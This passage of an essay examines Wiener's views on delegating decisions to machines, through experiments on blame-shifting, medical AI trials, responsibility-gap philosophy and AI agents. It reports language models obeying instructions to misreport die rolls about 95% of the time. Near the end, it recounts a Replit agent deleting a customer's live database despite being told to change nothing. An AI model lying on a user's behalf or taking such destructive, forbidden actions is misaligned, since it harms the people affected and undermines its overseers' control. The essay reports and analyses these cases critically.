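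The agents differed much more than the instructions did. When told to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied only about 25 to 40 percent of the time, although they lost money by refusing. The language models complied about 95 percent of the time in the die task and 60 percent in the tax task. This supports Wiener's point about the silent subordinate who never gives his master a questioning glance. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. Köbis and colleagues could make the tested models refuse more often, most effectively by ending each request with an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls. A general reminder about fairness had much less effect on most of the models.

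The experiments give less support to Wiener's account of the motive. If people wanted a machine in order to escape responsibility, more of them should have chosen one when the instructions could be vague. Köbis and colleagues predicted this, but about half chose the program whichever way they had to instruct it. People took advantage of vague instructions when they had them, but did not seek them out. After trying the task both with and without delegating it, 74 percent of participants in the later studies said they would rather do such a task themselves. Questions about moral emotions produced no clear pattern, so the studies did not show that people felt less guilty when they used vague instructions. A person with 25 cents to gain may behave differently from an official who faces a disastrous decision.

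*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports that delegation made people behave better, not worse, in a game in which a group has to contribute enough to prevent a shared loss. It also cites an experiment by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a person. Those people were not delegating to the machine, so they may have cheated more because they saw no one to wrong, rather than because they had someone else to blame.

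### Do onlookers blame the delegator less?

An official who wants to escape blame needs other people to accept his excuse. Feier and colleagues tested whether they do, with 149 participants at a German university in 2019. Each participant solved ten logic puzzles and then decided whether his own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's pay. For about half of them the agent was a person, and for the rest it was a program that made mistakes as often as the human participants. Participants also said how much they would add to or take from the pay of the person who had made this choice for them, up to 4 euros. They gave separate answers for good and bad results, and for whether that person had delegated or not.

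On average, people gave a reward even after a failure, so the experiment measured leniency more than punishment. The table shows the average reward after a failure, in euro cents.

| Available agent | Decider used own answers | Decider delegated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 73 | 83 | 10 |
| Program | 85 | 130 | 44 |

The difference was statistically significant for the program (p = 0.041) but not for the person (p = 0.559). Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to a machine but not to another person. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds because they don't report a test comparing the 44 cents directly with the 10 cents, which is needed to show that machines are better for shifting blame. A rough calculation from their published figures gives a p-value of about 0.2 for that comparison, so a gap of this size could easily have arisen by chance. They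 call the experiment exploratory and say that others need to repeat it.

Their participants did not seem to expect leniency either. About 56 percent delegated to a program and 46 percent to a person, which is not a significant difference. Those who thought they had made more mistakes in the puzzles were more likely to delegate, which is a sensible reason unrelated to blame.

Feier and colleagues cite an experiment by Strobel and Kirchkamp in which people who shared a decision with a machine felt about as responsible and guilty as those who shared it with a person. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) reports that people treated a partner about as well when he had chosen to let a language model decide for him as when the model had taken over at random. Participants generally considered it appropriate to delegate openly. The anthropologist Madeleine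 Clare Elish argues that the reverse of Wiener's problem can also occur, when the human operator of an automated system becomes a "moral crumple zone" and takes the blame for an accident he could not have prevented. The system's owner can then shift blame to the operator as well as to the machine.

No experiment of this kind can show that the delegator *is* less responsible. Researchers can measure what people do, how guilty they say they feel and how much others would pay or punish them, but a firing squad's blank cartridge might improve all these measures without changing what the men did. Feier and colleagues doubt that their participants would defend the leniency they showed. Each participant judged only one kind of agent, so nobody had to explain why a delegator should be excused more for a program's failure than for a person's.

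The die game gives better evidence on this point because Köbis and colleagues also checked what people expected the program to do. They showed the sets of training examples to a separate group, whose most common prediction for each set was correct. The participants who chose the dishonest examples therefore probably knew that the program would lie for them. They were as responsible for the lies as if they had typed the false numbers themselves.

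## Which tasks did Wiener want to leave to people?

In chapter VI of *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener asks how much work officials can hand over to machines while remaining responsible for it. He thought they could hand over much of it. His rule, adapted from Jesus's answer about paying taxes to Caesar, was to "render unto man the things which are man's" and give the computer what belongs to the computer. He thought this position was equally far from that of gadget worshipers and that of people who considered any mechanical aid to thought blasphemous.

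Applying the rule requires deciding which tasks belong to people and which to machines. Wiener credited machines with speed and uniformity. A computer could do in a day the calculations that would take a team of people a year, with few mistakes. He left the choice of purposes to people because he thought any sensible person would put human purposes first. He also left them work with vague ideas, because the brain could handle these and the computers of 1964 could not. Poets and painters, for example, start with material that a computer would have to reject as formless. In his last interview, he told U.S. News & World Report that computers were very good with well-presented data but no match for people with data that "haven't yet jelled". He would not call intuition impossible for a computer, but he said it was much weaker and not worth the expense.

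Better machines don't refute Wiener's claim about purposes, which is moral, but they could make his claim about vague ideas out of date. He limited that claim to the machines of his day and supported it by comparing sizes. A neuron had about a millionth the volume of the smallest transistor, so a computer with one transistor for each neuron in the brain would fill a sphere thirty feet across, and in practice a large office building. Nvidia's Blackwell processor, announced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors, more than twice the number of neurons in a brain, and fits in a hand. A transistor does much less than a neuron, so neither comparison proves much about ability. But language models now routinely work from vague requests. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported that ordinary readers could not reliably tell poems by an early version of ChatGPT from poems by Shakespeare, Dickinson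 and others, and on average rated the machine's poems higher.

If people keep only the tasks they do better than machines, their share of the work shrinks as machines improve. Wiener expected machines to take many more jobs and concluded in the interview that "we can no longer value a man by the jobs he does." His rule covered only how to divide work, not what people are worth.

He applied it to nuclear war in the same interview. People were asking for machines that would tell them when to push the button. Wiener wanted machines that would calculate what would happen if people pushed it under many different circumstances, and warn them when not to, while leaving the choice to people.

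### The artificial hand

Wiener's simplest example of a system that mixes human and mechanical parts was a man with a wooden leg, but he found artificial hands more interesting. A man who loses a hand at the wrist keeps most of the muscles that moved it, because they are in the forearm. When he tries to close the missing hand, these muscles still contract and produce small voltages, which electrodes pick up. Transistor circuits amplify and combine the signals, and battery-powered motors move the artificial fingers. He learns to use the hand quickly because he sends the same nerve signals as before. Wiener reported that Russian engineers had already made such hands and that some amputees had gone back to work with them.

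Because a hand also feels, Wiener proposed putting pressure gauges in the artificial fingers to drive vibrators against the skin of the stump. The wearer would learn to treat the vibrations as touch, and his remaining muscles would still give him some sense of movement.

An artificial hand is the easiest case of work shared between a person and a machine. The wearer decides what to pick up and corrects his grip as he goes, while the motors supply the force. If the fingers start to crush a paper cup, he relaxes. The hand makes no decisions that he needs to check. Electric hands that work this way later became ordinary medical products, although most still give the wearer little sense of touch.

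For Wiener, prostheses also included devices that replace parts people never had. A ship's propeller serves as a dolphin's flukes, and radar as an eagle's eyes. By that standard almost any tool is a prosthesis, but the comparison does not fit a machine that makes its own choices.

### Translation and its schoolteacher

A translating machine makes choices, and somebody has to judge them. In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted to know what the other was saying, and neither had enough translators. Wiener thought no existing program could be trusted when something very important depended on the translation. He put his hopes in a learning machine, which would need a test of success. Success is easy to test in checkers but hard to test in translation. Somebody had to either write a complete set of rules for a good translation or judge without them, and Wiener did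 not expect linguists to produce the rules in the foreseeable future.

Wiener suggested a partial test of machine translation. One machine translates an English text into Danish, an independent machine translates it back, and a person who knows English judges whether the result is equivalent to the original. The advantage of this test is that the judge doesn't need to know Danish. Wiener called it necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the first machine translates "dog" as *kat*, the Danish for "cat", and the second translates *kat* as "dog". The English comes back intact even though the Danish is wrong. Two machines that changed nothing would also pass. Passing isn't strictly necessary for the first machine to be accurate either, since a perfect Danish version will fail if the second machine garbles it.

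For a translation machine to really learn, Wiener wanted an expert translator to set it exercises and criticize its work, as a schoolteacher does with pupils. The machine might eventually learn enough to manage without the expert, apart from an occasional refresher course. It could also offer several versions of each sentence and let the expert choose. Wiener thought a translation office would still need a linguist it could trust, and he said the best anyone could hope for was that the machine would help that linguist get through more text.

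Translation programs now learn mainly from millions of sentences that people have already translated. Training adjusts a neural network's weights to make the human translation more probable. Wiener was right that nobody would write the rules. His round trip has also become a training method. In 2016 Di He and colleagues had two programs, one translating from English to French and the other back, improve each other partly according to how well the original sentence could be recovered. The researchers also rewarded intermediate sentences that looked like natural French. That stops the programs from leaving the English unchanged, though it might not stop them from swapping the words for two animals.

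Training on human judgments most closely resembles the role of Wiener's schoolteacher. Developers show people several answers from a language model and ask which is best. A second network learns to predict their choices, and the model is then trained to give answers that this network scores highly. When OpenAI trained a small model this way in 2022, using about 40 contractors, people preferred its answers to those of a model more than 100 times its size that had not been trained this way. The contractors applied a standard they could not have written out as rules, and the second network took over judging the answers, much as Wiener had hoped the machine's memory would.

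But a schoolteacher knows the subject, and a person judging a model's answers may not. Someone who reads only English and has to choose between two translations of a Danish letter will probably choose the smoother one, even if it mistranslates the letter, and a model trained on such choices learns to write smoothly.

Wiener's doubts about machine translation proved too strong for everyday use, since people now translate menus, messages and whole websites by machine without a linguist's help. His caution has held up better for texts where one error can do great damage. In 2024 the US health department told hospitals and other organizations it funds to have a qualified human translator review machine translations of critical texts.

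### Goals that go out of date

Wiener thought his argument about translation applied at least as strongly to medical diagnosis. A machine might help pick out the facts a doctor uses, but it did not need to complete the diagnosis without the doctor. He warned that a "closed, permanent policy" in a medical machine would sooner or later cause much ill health and many deaths. A policy is closed if the machine reaches its conclusion without a doctor, and permanent if nobody revises it.

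Wiener also worried about permanence outside medicine. He borrowed the word *homeostasis*, which physiologists use for the way a body keeps its temperature and chemistry steady, and applied it to society. Feedback can hold a condition steady, but it does not show whether that condition is still the right one. If a hospital turns a nursery into a vaccine store, a thermostat still set for newborns will keep the room too warm for the vaccines. Wiener wrote that people could not assume "the all-wisdom of any single epoch", so each generation had to reconsider what its arrangements were keeping steady.

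He had made this argument in his 1961 article for the Moscow journal *Voprosy Filosofii*. According to *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, cybernetics was publicly ridiculed in the Soviet Union until 1954, the year after Stalin died. Over the next decade, scientists, philosophers and bureaucrats came to support it as the science best suited to building a Communist society. So Wiener was using a newly fashionable science to tell planners that no plan should be permanent, though he objected just as much to a fixed faith in free enterprise.

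He never explained who should carry out the review or what should prompt it, and once a generation is much too rarely for software. An example of such a review is the study of a program that many American health systems used to select patients for extra care. As Sánchez (2026) explains in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review article on AI in clinical reasoning, the program used past spending on patients to estimate how sick they were. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, so the program passed over many Black patients who needed help, even though it was accurate at the goal its designers had given it. Researchers found the fault by examining the records of almost 50,000 patients. When they simulated selecting patients by a direct measure of illness, the share of Black patients among those chosen rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

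A nurse who checked the program's choices one at a time would have had little chance of noticing this. The same is true of a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used, with doctors present, before anyone independent had tested it. Outside testers later found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Reviewing a system's goals and performance is a good candidate for Wiener's list of human tasks, but it is a different job from supervising individual decisions.

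### Mammograms with two readers, one or none

The best evidence for the kind of partnership Wiener wanted in medicine comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that procedure or to one with AI support. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them (Lund University, *AI support in breast cancer screening*).

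Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, and false alarms were equally rare in both groups. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI support, although a difference that small could be due to chance. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had found that AI support cut the radiologists' reading by 44.3%. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many women were treated for cancers that would never have harmed them.

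*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial of 31,301 women in which an AI classified low-risk mammograms as normal without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. This reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but 14.8% more women were called back for further tests. No woman depended on the AI alone, because two radiologists also read every mammogram in the usual way for comparison. Even so, the trial is evidence against Wiener's insistence that a doctor take part in every diagnosis, at least for a narrow task with a clear result.

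Later evidence gives more support to his warning about permanent policies. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that a Google system found 54.1% of cancers in British mammograms, including those diagnosed up to 39 months later, while the first human reader found 43.7%. But when the system ran at 12 clinics, the new cases differed enough from the old ones that it needed a new threshold for recalling women.

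Human critics can also reject good advice along with bad. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used the same Google system in place of the second reader on the records of about 45,600 British women. Pairs of experts settled the disagreements. They spared nearly 3,900 women without cancer an unnecessary recall, but they also overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or developed it later. In 36 of the 84 cases where the cancer's location was known, the AI had correctly flagged the woman for recall but marked the wrong place, so the experts had some reason to overrule it.

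### When the machine does better alone

Wiener assumed that a doctor with a machine would diagnose better than the machine alone. Several trials of language models contradict this assumption. Sánchez describes one in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors complex written cases. Access to GPT-4 hardly changed the doctors' scores, although GPT-4 alone did much better. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists, diagnosed difficult kidney cases. It also cites an experiment by Everett and colleagues with two ways of combining doctors and AI.

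The fourth row of the table comes from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 46 physicians answered multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After giving their own answers, the physicians saw those of an AI system called CORA, along with its cited sources, and could change their minds. CORA's own score on these questions is not a headline result of the paper, but it can be calculated from the reported counts.

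| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The physicians in the CORA study made 736 decisions. In 31 of these, CORA was wrong and the physicians kept their own correct answers. But in 61 others they stayed wrong although CORA was right, and in 6 they abandoned a correct answer that CORA had also given. They therefore got 36 fewer decisions right than CORA would have alone, a difference of about 5 percentage points. Similarly, the kidney doctors corrected only 85 of the 178 wrong answers for which the AI offered the right one.

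Other results are less stark. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* found no significant difference between doctors with AI and AI alone, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large one. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had 101 American physicians write plans for cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Those with AI did better than those without, but still worse than many AI systems. If the physicians had added all of their AI assistant's recommendations to their own plans, they would have done better than they did and better than the assistant, so they knew things that its recommendations didn't include. People and AI can do better together than either does alone, but *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a review of 52 health care studies, by Liu and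 colleagues, in which this happened less often than expected.

Wiener could fairly have replied to these trials that the information in a written case has already been organized. Somebody has talked to the patient, decided which complaints mattered and left out the rest. The trials therefore test the part of diagnosis that he thought computers were good at. They provide little evidence about diagnosing a frightened patient who gives three different accounts of the same pain. But they do undermine the idea that a doctor should always make the final decision once the facts are on paper.

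### Trusting the machine too much

The physicians in the CORA study who ignored good advice also followed bad advice, especially when a source seemed to support it. When they had the right answer and CORA had the wrong one, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of CORA's sources seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, but the difference is very large. The citations were meant to help physicians check the machine, but they also made its mistakes more convincing.

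Sánchez describes a more severe test, by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were always right, which built up trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Real systems make far fewer errors, so the experiment shows that experts can be misled but doesn't measure how often this happens in a clinic. In another experiment, wrong advice misled physicians about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI.

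Doctors already reject much of the machine's good advice, so telling them to trust it less would not solve this. They need to know *when* to trust it, and that depends on how easily they can check its advice. A radiologist can look again at a spot that the AI has marked. A doctor who reads a fluent argument for a rare disease may have to redo most of the diagnosis to find the flaw. Sánchez suggests this may be why AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, though nobody has tested the idea directly. Wiener's idea of translating a text into Danish and back was similarly good because it let people check a translation they could not have made themselves.

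Omissions are especially hard to check because an incomplete answer can look just like a complete one. More than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in AI recommendations were omissions. In a small British experiment that Sánchez cites, ten readers of mammograms caught 71% of a set of cancers without AI, but 39% with an AI that had missed those same cancers.

### The moral crumple zone

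Wu and colleagues write that language models cannot reliably signal uncertainty, yet developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel went out when the system signaled the valve to close, whether or not it did. The operators believed the valve had closed and cut back the emergency cooling. Many people blamed them for the accident. Wiener had said that whoever gives a command needs a message back to know whether it has worked, but the plant's designers had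 given the operators a light that showed only that the command had been sent.

An overseer like this is supposed to criticize the machine's decisions but lacks the means to do so. He may have no time to examine them, no independent information, or no authority to stop the machine. Wiener's argument about the official with the button therefore applies less to him than to the people who designed his job and called it oversight. A doctor may not even have a safe way to do this job because, according to Sánchez, he risks blame for a wrong diagnosis if he follows a wrong recommendation and for ignoring a right one if he rejects it.

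Checking a machine's work can also weaken the skill that checking requires. At four Polish clinics, experienced doctors began using AI to spot growths called adenomas during bowel examinations. In examinations done without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the change and 22.4% in the three months after. The study, by Budzyń and colleagues, had no control group, so a change in the patients may account for some of the decline. But if using AI contributed to it, working with the machine makes doctors worse at checking it. Wiener's translation office relied on a linguist "whose ability and judgment could be trusted", but Wiener did not say how the linguist would stay in practice once the machine was doing most of the translating.

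## Who is to blame when a machine learns something nobody intended?

When a machine goes wrong, its designers seem a better choice to blame than an overseer who had no means of checking it. But a learning machine keeps changing after its designers have finished with it, and Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that blaming them would sometimes be unjust too.

Matthias begins with machines that do not learn. The manual describes what such a machine will do in normal use, so an operator who follows it controls the machine and is responsible for the results. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If its owner burns his house down with it, he is at fault, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Sometimes nobody is at fault and society bears the loss, for example when a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio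 signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole.

His argument about learning machines goes like this:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if he knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules while in use, in response to surroundings that its designer does not control.
3. The designer therefore cannot predict or prevent the particular things it does later. The operator cannot either, because no manual can describe them.
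4. Often nobody can supervise the machine, because it is too fast or has better information than the operator.
5. Society will not give such machines up, because fixed programs cannot do the same work.
6. So machines will do harm for which nobody can justly be blamed.

Matthias calls this the responsibility gap and describes how designers gradually lose control. Someone who writes a program line by line can inspect every instruction, but the designer of a neural network chooses only its structure. What the network learns is stored in its many weights, which the designer can examine only by testing. If the network keeps learning in use, the tests go out of date, and it has to make errors because it learns by trial and error. The programmer becomes a "creator" of "software organisms", much like the inventor whom Wiener called a limited creator.

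One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system that learns the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but it could not have predicted this wait. Matthias says statistics don't help here, because knowing that 97% of elevators work almost perfectly doesn't rule out errors.

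The maker of a learning machine may be to blame if it knew that some failures would happen, even without knowing which. A cannery that knows one tin in 10,000 is contaminated cannot say which one, but nobody would excuse it for that reason. Similarly, the elevator's manufacturer knew that a system that experiments on passengers would strand some of them. It could have added a rule that nobody waits longer than five minutes, whatever the system had learned.

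Matthias's medical example is even less convincing. A program diagnoses lung cancer from images of cells, for use in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer by accepting more false alarms, and Matthias concludes that nobody can blame them for the false alarms if they made the program's limits clear. That is plausible, but it has little to do with losing control, because the designers chose this balance of errors deliberately. If they are blameless, it is because they made a good choice.

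### Sparrow's robot bomber

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) makes a similar argument about weapons. Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, but it did not malfunction or mistake the soldiers for someone else. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when a machine does it.

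The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army took on the risk. And the more the aircraft learns from experience, the less the programmers determine its choices. Sparrow compares them to the parents of children who have left home. The case for blaming the commanding officer is stronger, since an officer who fires artillery is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. But shells do not choose their targets, and Sparrow thinks it becomes unfair to blame the officer once the machine really does. People could punish the machine itself only if they could make it suffer and would feel that they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent, and Sparrow saw no prospect of such a machine.

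Matthias thought society would have to find a way to live with the gap. Sparrow concluded that nobody should use these weapons. In his view, a war can be fought justly only if someone can answer for each death, because otherwise an army treats its enemies like vermin. He thought requiring a human to approve each attack would help only for a while, since combat was becoming too fast for human decisions.

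Who is to blame depends largely on what it means for a machine to "really" choose, which Sparrow admits is somewhat mysterious. If it means only that people can't always predict what the weapon will do, he grants that the comparison with artillery may hold, in which case the officer is responsible. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the same journal, argues that it is incoherent to suppose that a weapon makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them. But Sparrow had given a similar example in child soldiers, who make decisions but are too young to be fully responsible for them.

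The example also weakens Sparrow's argument. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of using children under 15 as soldiers. The prosecution did not have to show that he controlled each child's decisions, because using them as soldiers was itself the crime. Sparrow could accept this, since he also thinks it wrong to send such fighters into battle. But then an officer who sends out a robot can be held responsible for sending it.

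In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. They call this "blank check" responsibility. A general who accepted it would have a strong reason to demand thorough tests. But if he demanded them and a robot still committed an atrocity, punishing him would hold him to his promise without showing that he deserved the punishment.

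### Knowing that one does not know

Wiener had accepted Matthias's second step forty years earlier, when he wrote that a designer might not foresee all the habits of a learning machine. But he would not accept this lack of foresight as an excuse. Matthias asks what people knew about the particular harm. Wiener's official cannot foresee the harm either, but Wiener blames him for letting the machine decide when he knows he cannot foresee it.

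In 1954 Wiener had also distinguished a machine's *preferences*, which leave other behavior possible, from its *constraints*, which nothing it learns can change. Unless the rules of chess are constraints, a chess machine that learns may change "without notice" into one doing "a totally different task". Designers can therefore limit what a machine learns even when they cannot foresee it. The five-minute limit on the elevator would be such a constraint.

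Wiener added that badly chosen opponents could ruin a good learning machine, as the wrong riders ruin a horse. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay, and within a day users had it posting racist messages. The company withdrew it, apologized, and took full responsibility for not foreseeing the possibility, though it could have used Matthias's argument as an excuse.

Wiener also discusses ignorance without assigning blame. In the same book he describes a tragic world that punishes the arrogant and also the man "whose sole crime is ignorance of the gods and the world around him". A person can suffer for his ignorance without deserving to. Matthias wanted to prevent this injustice, which Wiener's talk of punishment makes easy to miss.

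### Blaming the release

The reply to Matthias closest to Wiener's view holds that designers are responsible for releasing a machine whose behavior they cannot predict. Sparrow finds an earlier defense of designers' responsibility in a 1999 article by the philosopher Arthur Kuflik.

A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he hits someone, but people blame him because he was sober when he decided to drink before driving. Philosophers call this *tracing*. Matthias's first step leaves it out, although John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose account of control inspired his, use it. They hold a person responsible for what he does without control if he lost control through something he did earlier and could reasonably have been expected to know where that might lead.

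He comes close to it in a footnote, saying that the manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* the elevator if the manual did not warn of its dangers. He calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safe system to sell instead. This is a good defense when it is true, but it excuses the company because the risk was worth taking. The company would have to show that, and also that it took reasonable precautions.

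Tracing has its own weakness, because somebody has to decide how precisely the designer should have foreseen the harm. A company that sells a tutoring program can expect it to teach some wrong dates, but may not expect it to learn that students give higher ratings to easier lessons, and so to teach them less and less. If foreseeing some kind of harm is enough, every inventor is to blame for everything his invention does, but if he must foresee the exact harm, hardly anyone is to blame for what a learning machine does. The cannery example suggests a standard in between, under which a designer answers for the kinds of harm that a careful person in the business would have looked for.

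### Nissenbaum's four barriers

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum worried about harms with no one to blame in 1996, eight years before Matthias, and her main example, the Therac-25, could not learn. This radiation machine for treating cancer gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and several of them died. One cause was a programming error that appeared only when an operator corrected the settings quickly. The manufacturer had reused software from earlier machines and left out the hardware locks that had kept those machines safe.

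Nissenbaum thought that people were to blame for such accidents, but that four barriers kept them from being identified or from stepping forward. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, applies these barriers to machine learning.

She called the first "many hands". One group writes part of a program, another writes the rest, a third builds the hardware, and a manager who wrote none of the code decides when to sell the program. Machine learning adds people who collect the data, choose the type of model and pick the best of many training runs. They often start from a model that another company has trained, which also had many contributors. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing the resulting harms as a technical problem that people can address.

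The second barrier is the habit of treating bugs as a natural hazard, like bad weather. Learning machines make this excuse more plausible because they always make some errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. Among 1,000 patients it will make about 60 mistakes, and its developers can say they expected each one. If it makes 150, they can call the excess a bug. With these two excuses, they can avoid taking responsibility for any particular patient's misdiagnosis.

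The third barrier is blaming the computer. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting death, since the bullet plays a part but has no intentions. Developers can also blame chance. Changing the order of the training examples can noticeably change how well a program detects tumors, but somebody still decided how many versions to train, how to test them and which one to sell.

The last barrier is ownership without liability. A software company claims strong rights over its product but disclaims responsibility for it in the license. It may also refuse to let outsiders inspect the program, which it treats as a trade secret. Cooper and colleagues add that owners can blame the user, who then becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Their example is Tesla's response to accidents involving its Autopilot system.

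If Nissenbaum is right, many apparent gaps in responsibility only need a better investigation. The Therac-25 case supports her, because even someone who didn't know about the programming error could have criticized the decision to rely on software alone. But an investigation may also find that nobody did anything wrong. Suppose one company trains a model and correctly warns that it works only on adults. A second company builds a good product on it and repeats the warning in a long manual. A clinic reads the manual, but a fault in a third company's scanner, which had passed every test, has put the wrong age in a child's record. The clinic relies on the record and gives the child the wrong treatment, though the clinic and all three companies may have behaved reasonably.

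For harms that many people contribute to, Cooper and colleagues favor strict liability, which makes whoever is best placed to prevent the harm pay for it, even without proof of fault. This compensates the victim and gives the company a reason to be careful, but it does not establish who is to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* says that people often confuse liability with moral responsibility. Matthias deliberately treats them together in most of his paper, but his argument is much weaker when applied to liability, because a duty to pay need not depend on foresight.

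Contrary to the usual complaint, Masley argues in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable* that a large company's chatbot that causes harm is easier to hold accountable than anonymous people who do similar harm online. Critics can identify the company and put pressure on it, and the company can reprogram the chatbot. Masley has a point about correcting the behavior, but reprogramming a chatbot doesn't establish who should have done it sooner.

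### Four gaps, no gap, or a welcome one

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that the term "responsibility gap" covers four problems. Suppose a learning program wrongly stops a woman's welfare payments:

- There is a *culpability gap* if no human can rightly be blamed. This is Matthias's problem.
- There is a *moral accountability gap* if the official who relied on the program cannot explain to her what he did and why.
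- There is a *public accountability gap* if the welfare office cannot explain its decisions to citizens or their representatives.
- There is an *active responsibility gap* if the people who built or used the program did not know that they ought to check it, or had no means or motive to do so.

Finding a culprit would close only the first gap. An official could take the blame and resign without anyone in the office knowing why the payments had stopped. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want designers to make systems that respond to the relevant human reasons, and to ensure that at least one person understands the system and their own responsibility for it. Wiener's complaint about officials who do not treat a decision as their own mostly concerns the fourth gap.

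Daniel Tigard denies that learning machines create any gap in responsibility. He points out that people hold someone responsible by judging his character, demanding his reasons, and trying to change his behavior, and that they need not direct all three at the same person. After a program causes harm, they can demand reasons from its designers and correct or withdraw the program. This is true, but it may not satisfy a family that wants to see someone punished. Repairing the program does not meet that desire, and in 2016 John Danaher called the unmet desire for punishment a "retribution gap".

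Peter Königs was more cautious than Tigard. In 2022 he challenged those who believe in responsibility gaps to say exactly when the gaps occur and why they would be bad. Nobody is to blame when lightning kills a golfer, and that doesn't make his death any worse. Königs argued that neither the likely consequences of such gaps nor the ethics of war gives good reason for concern. But learning machines differ from lightning because companies sell them, and those companies might test them less if they could never be blamed for what the machines learned. Strict liability would reduce that danger, but a rich company could pay for the harm and carry on.

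Danaher went further in 2022 and argued that a gap is sometimes welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, as when two patients need the last ventilator. A doctor who has to choose may suffer for years, even though there was no right answer. Danaher thought it could sometimes be better to let a machine decide, because this spares people the burden of a choice that nobody can make well.

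Wiener condemned the castaways who drew lots for much the same reason that Danaher might defend them. Danaher has the better case if the choice really is tragic and the procedure is fair. But a learning machine, unlike a fair lottery, can favor one group over another. If it learned from old records that patients from poor districts died more often, it might keep giving the ventilator to the richer patient. The hospital would then have spared its doctors some distress by making a tragic choice unjust, and whoever chose the machine would be responsible for that injustice.

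### AI agents

Much recent work concerns AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, often by using other programs. An article on AIhub, a website about AI research, gives three reasons why nobody may end up answering for the harm agents do. No single person or company controls everything that leads to the harm, agents act faster than people can step in, and existing norms assume that humans make decisions one after another. Nissenbaum had already described the first problem. Wiener described the second in 1960, when he warned that criticism of a machine might come too late to matter. With agents, these two problems make each other worse, because people cannot work out whom to call before the damage is done.

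In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing. The agent then wrote that this had been a catastrophic failure on its part. This should not be treated as a confession, because the agent could not pay for the damage or be punished for it. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began separating test databases from live ones automatically. It could have done so before, without predicting what any agent would do, so this was not a case of Matthias's gap. Replit should have made the protection of live data a constraint instead of leaving it to the agent's preferences.

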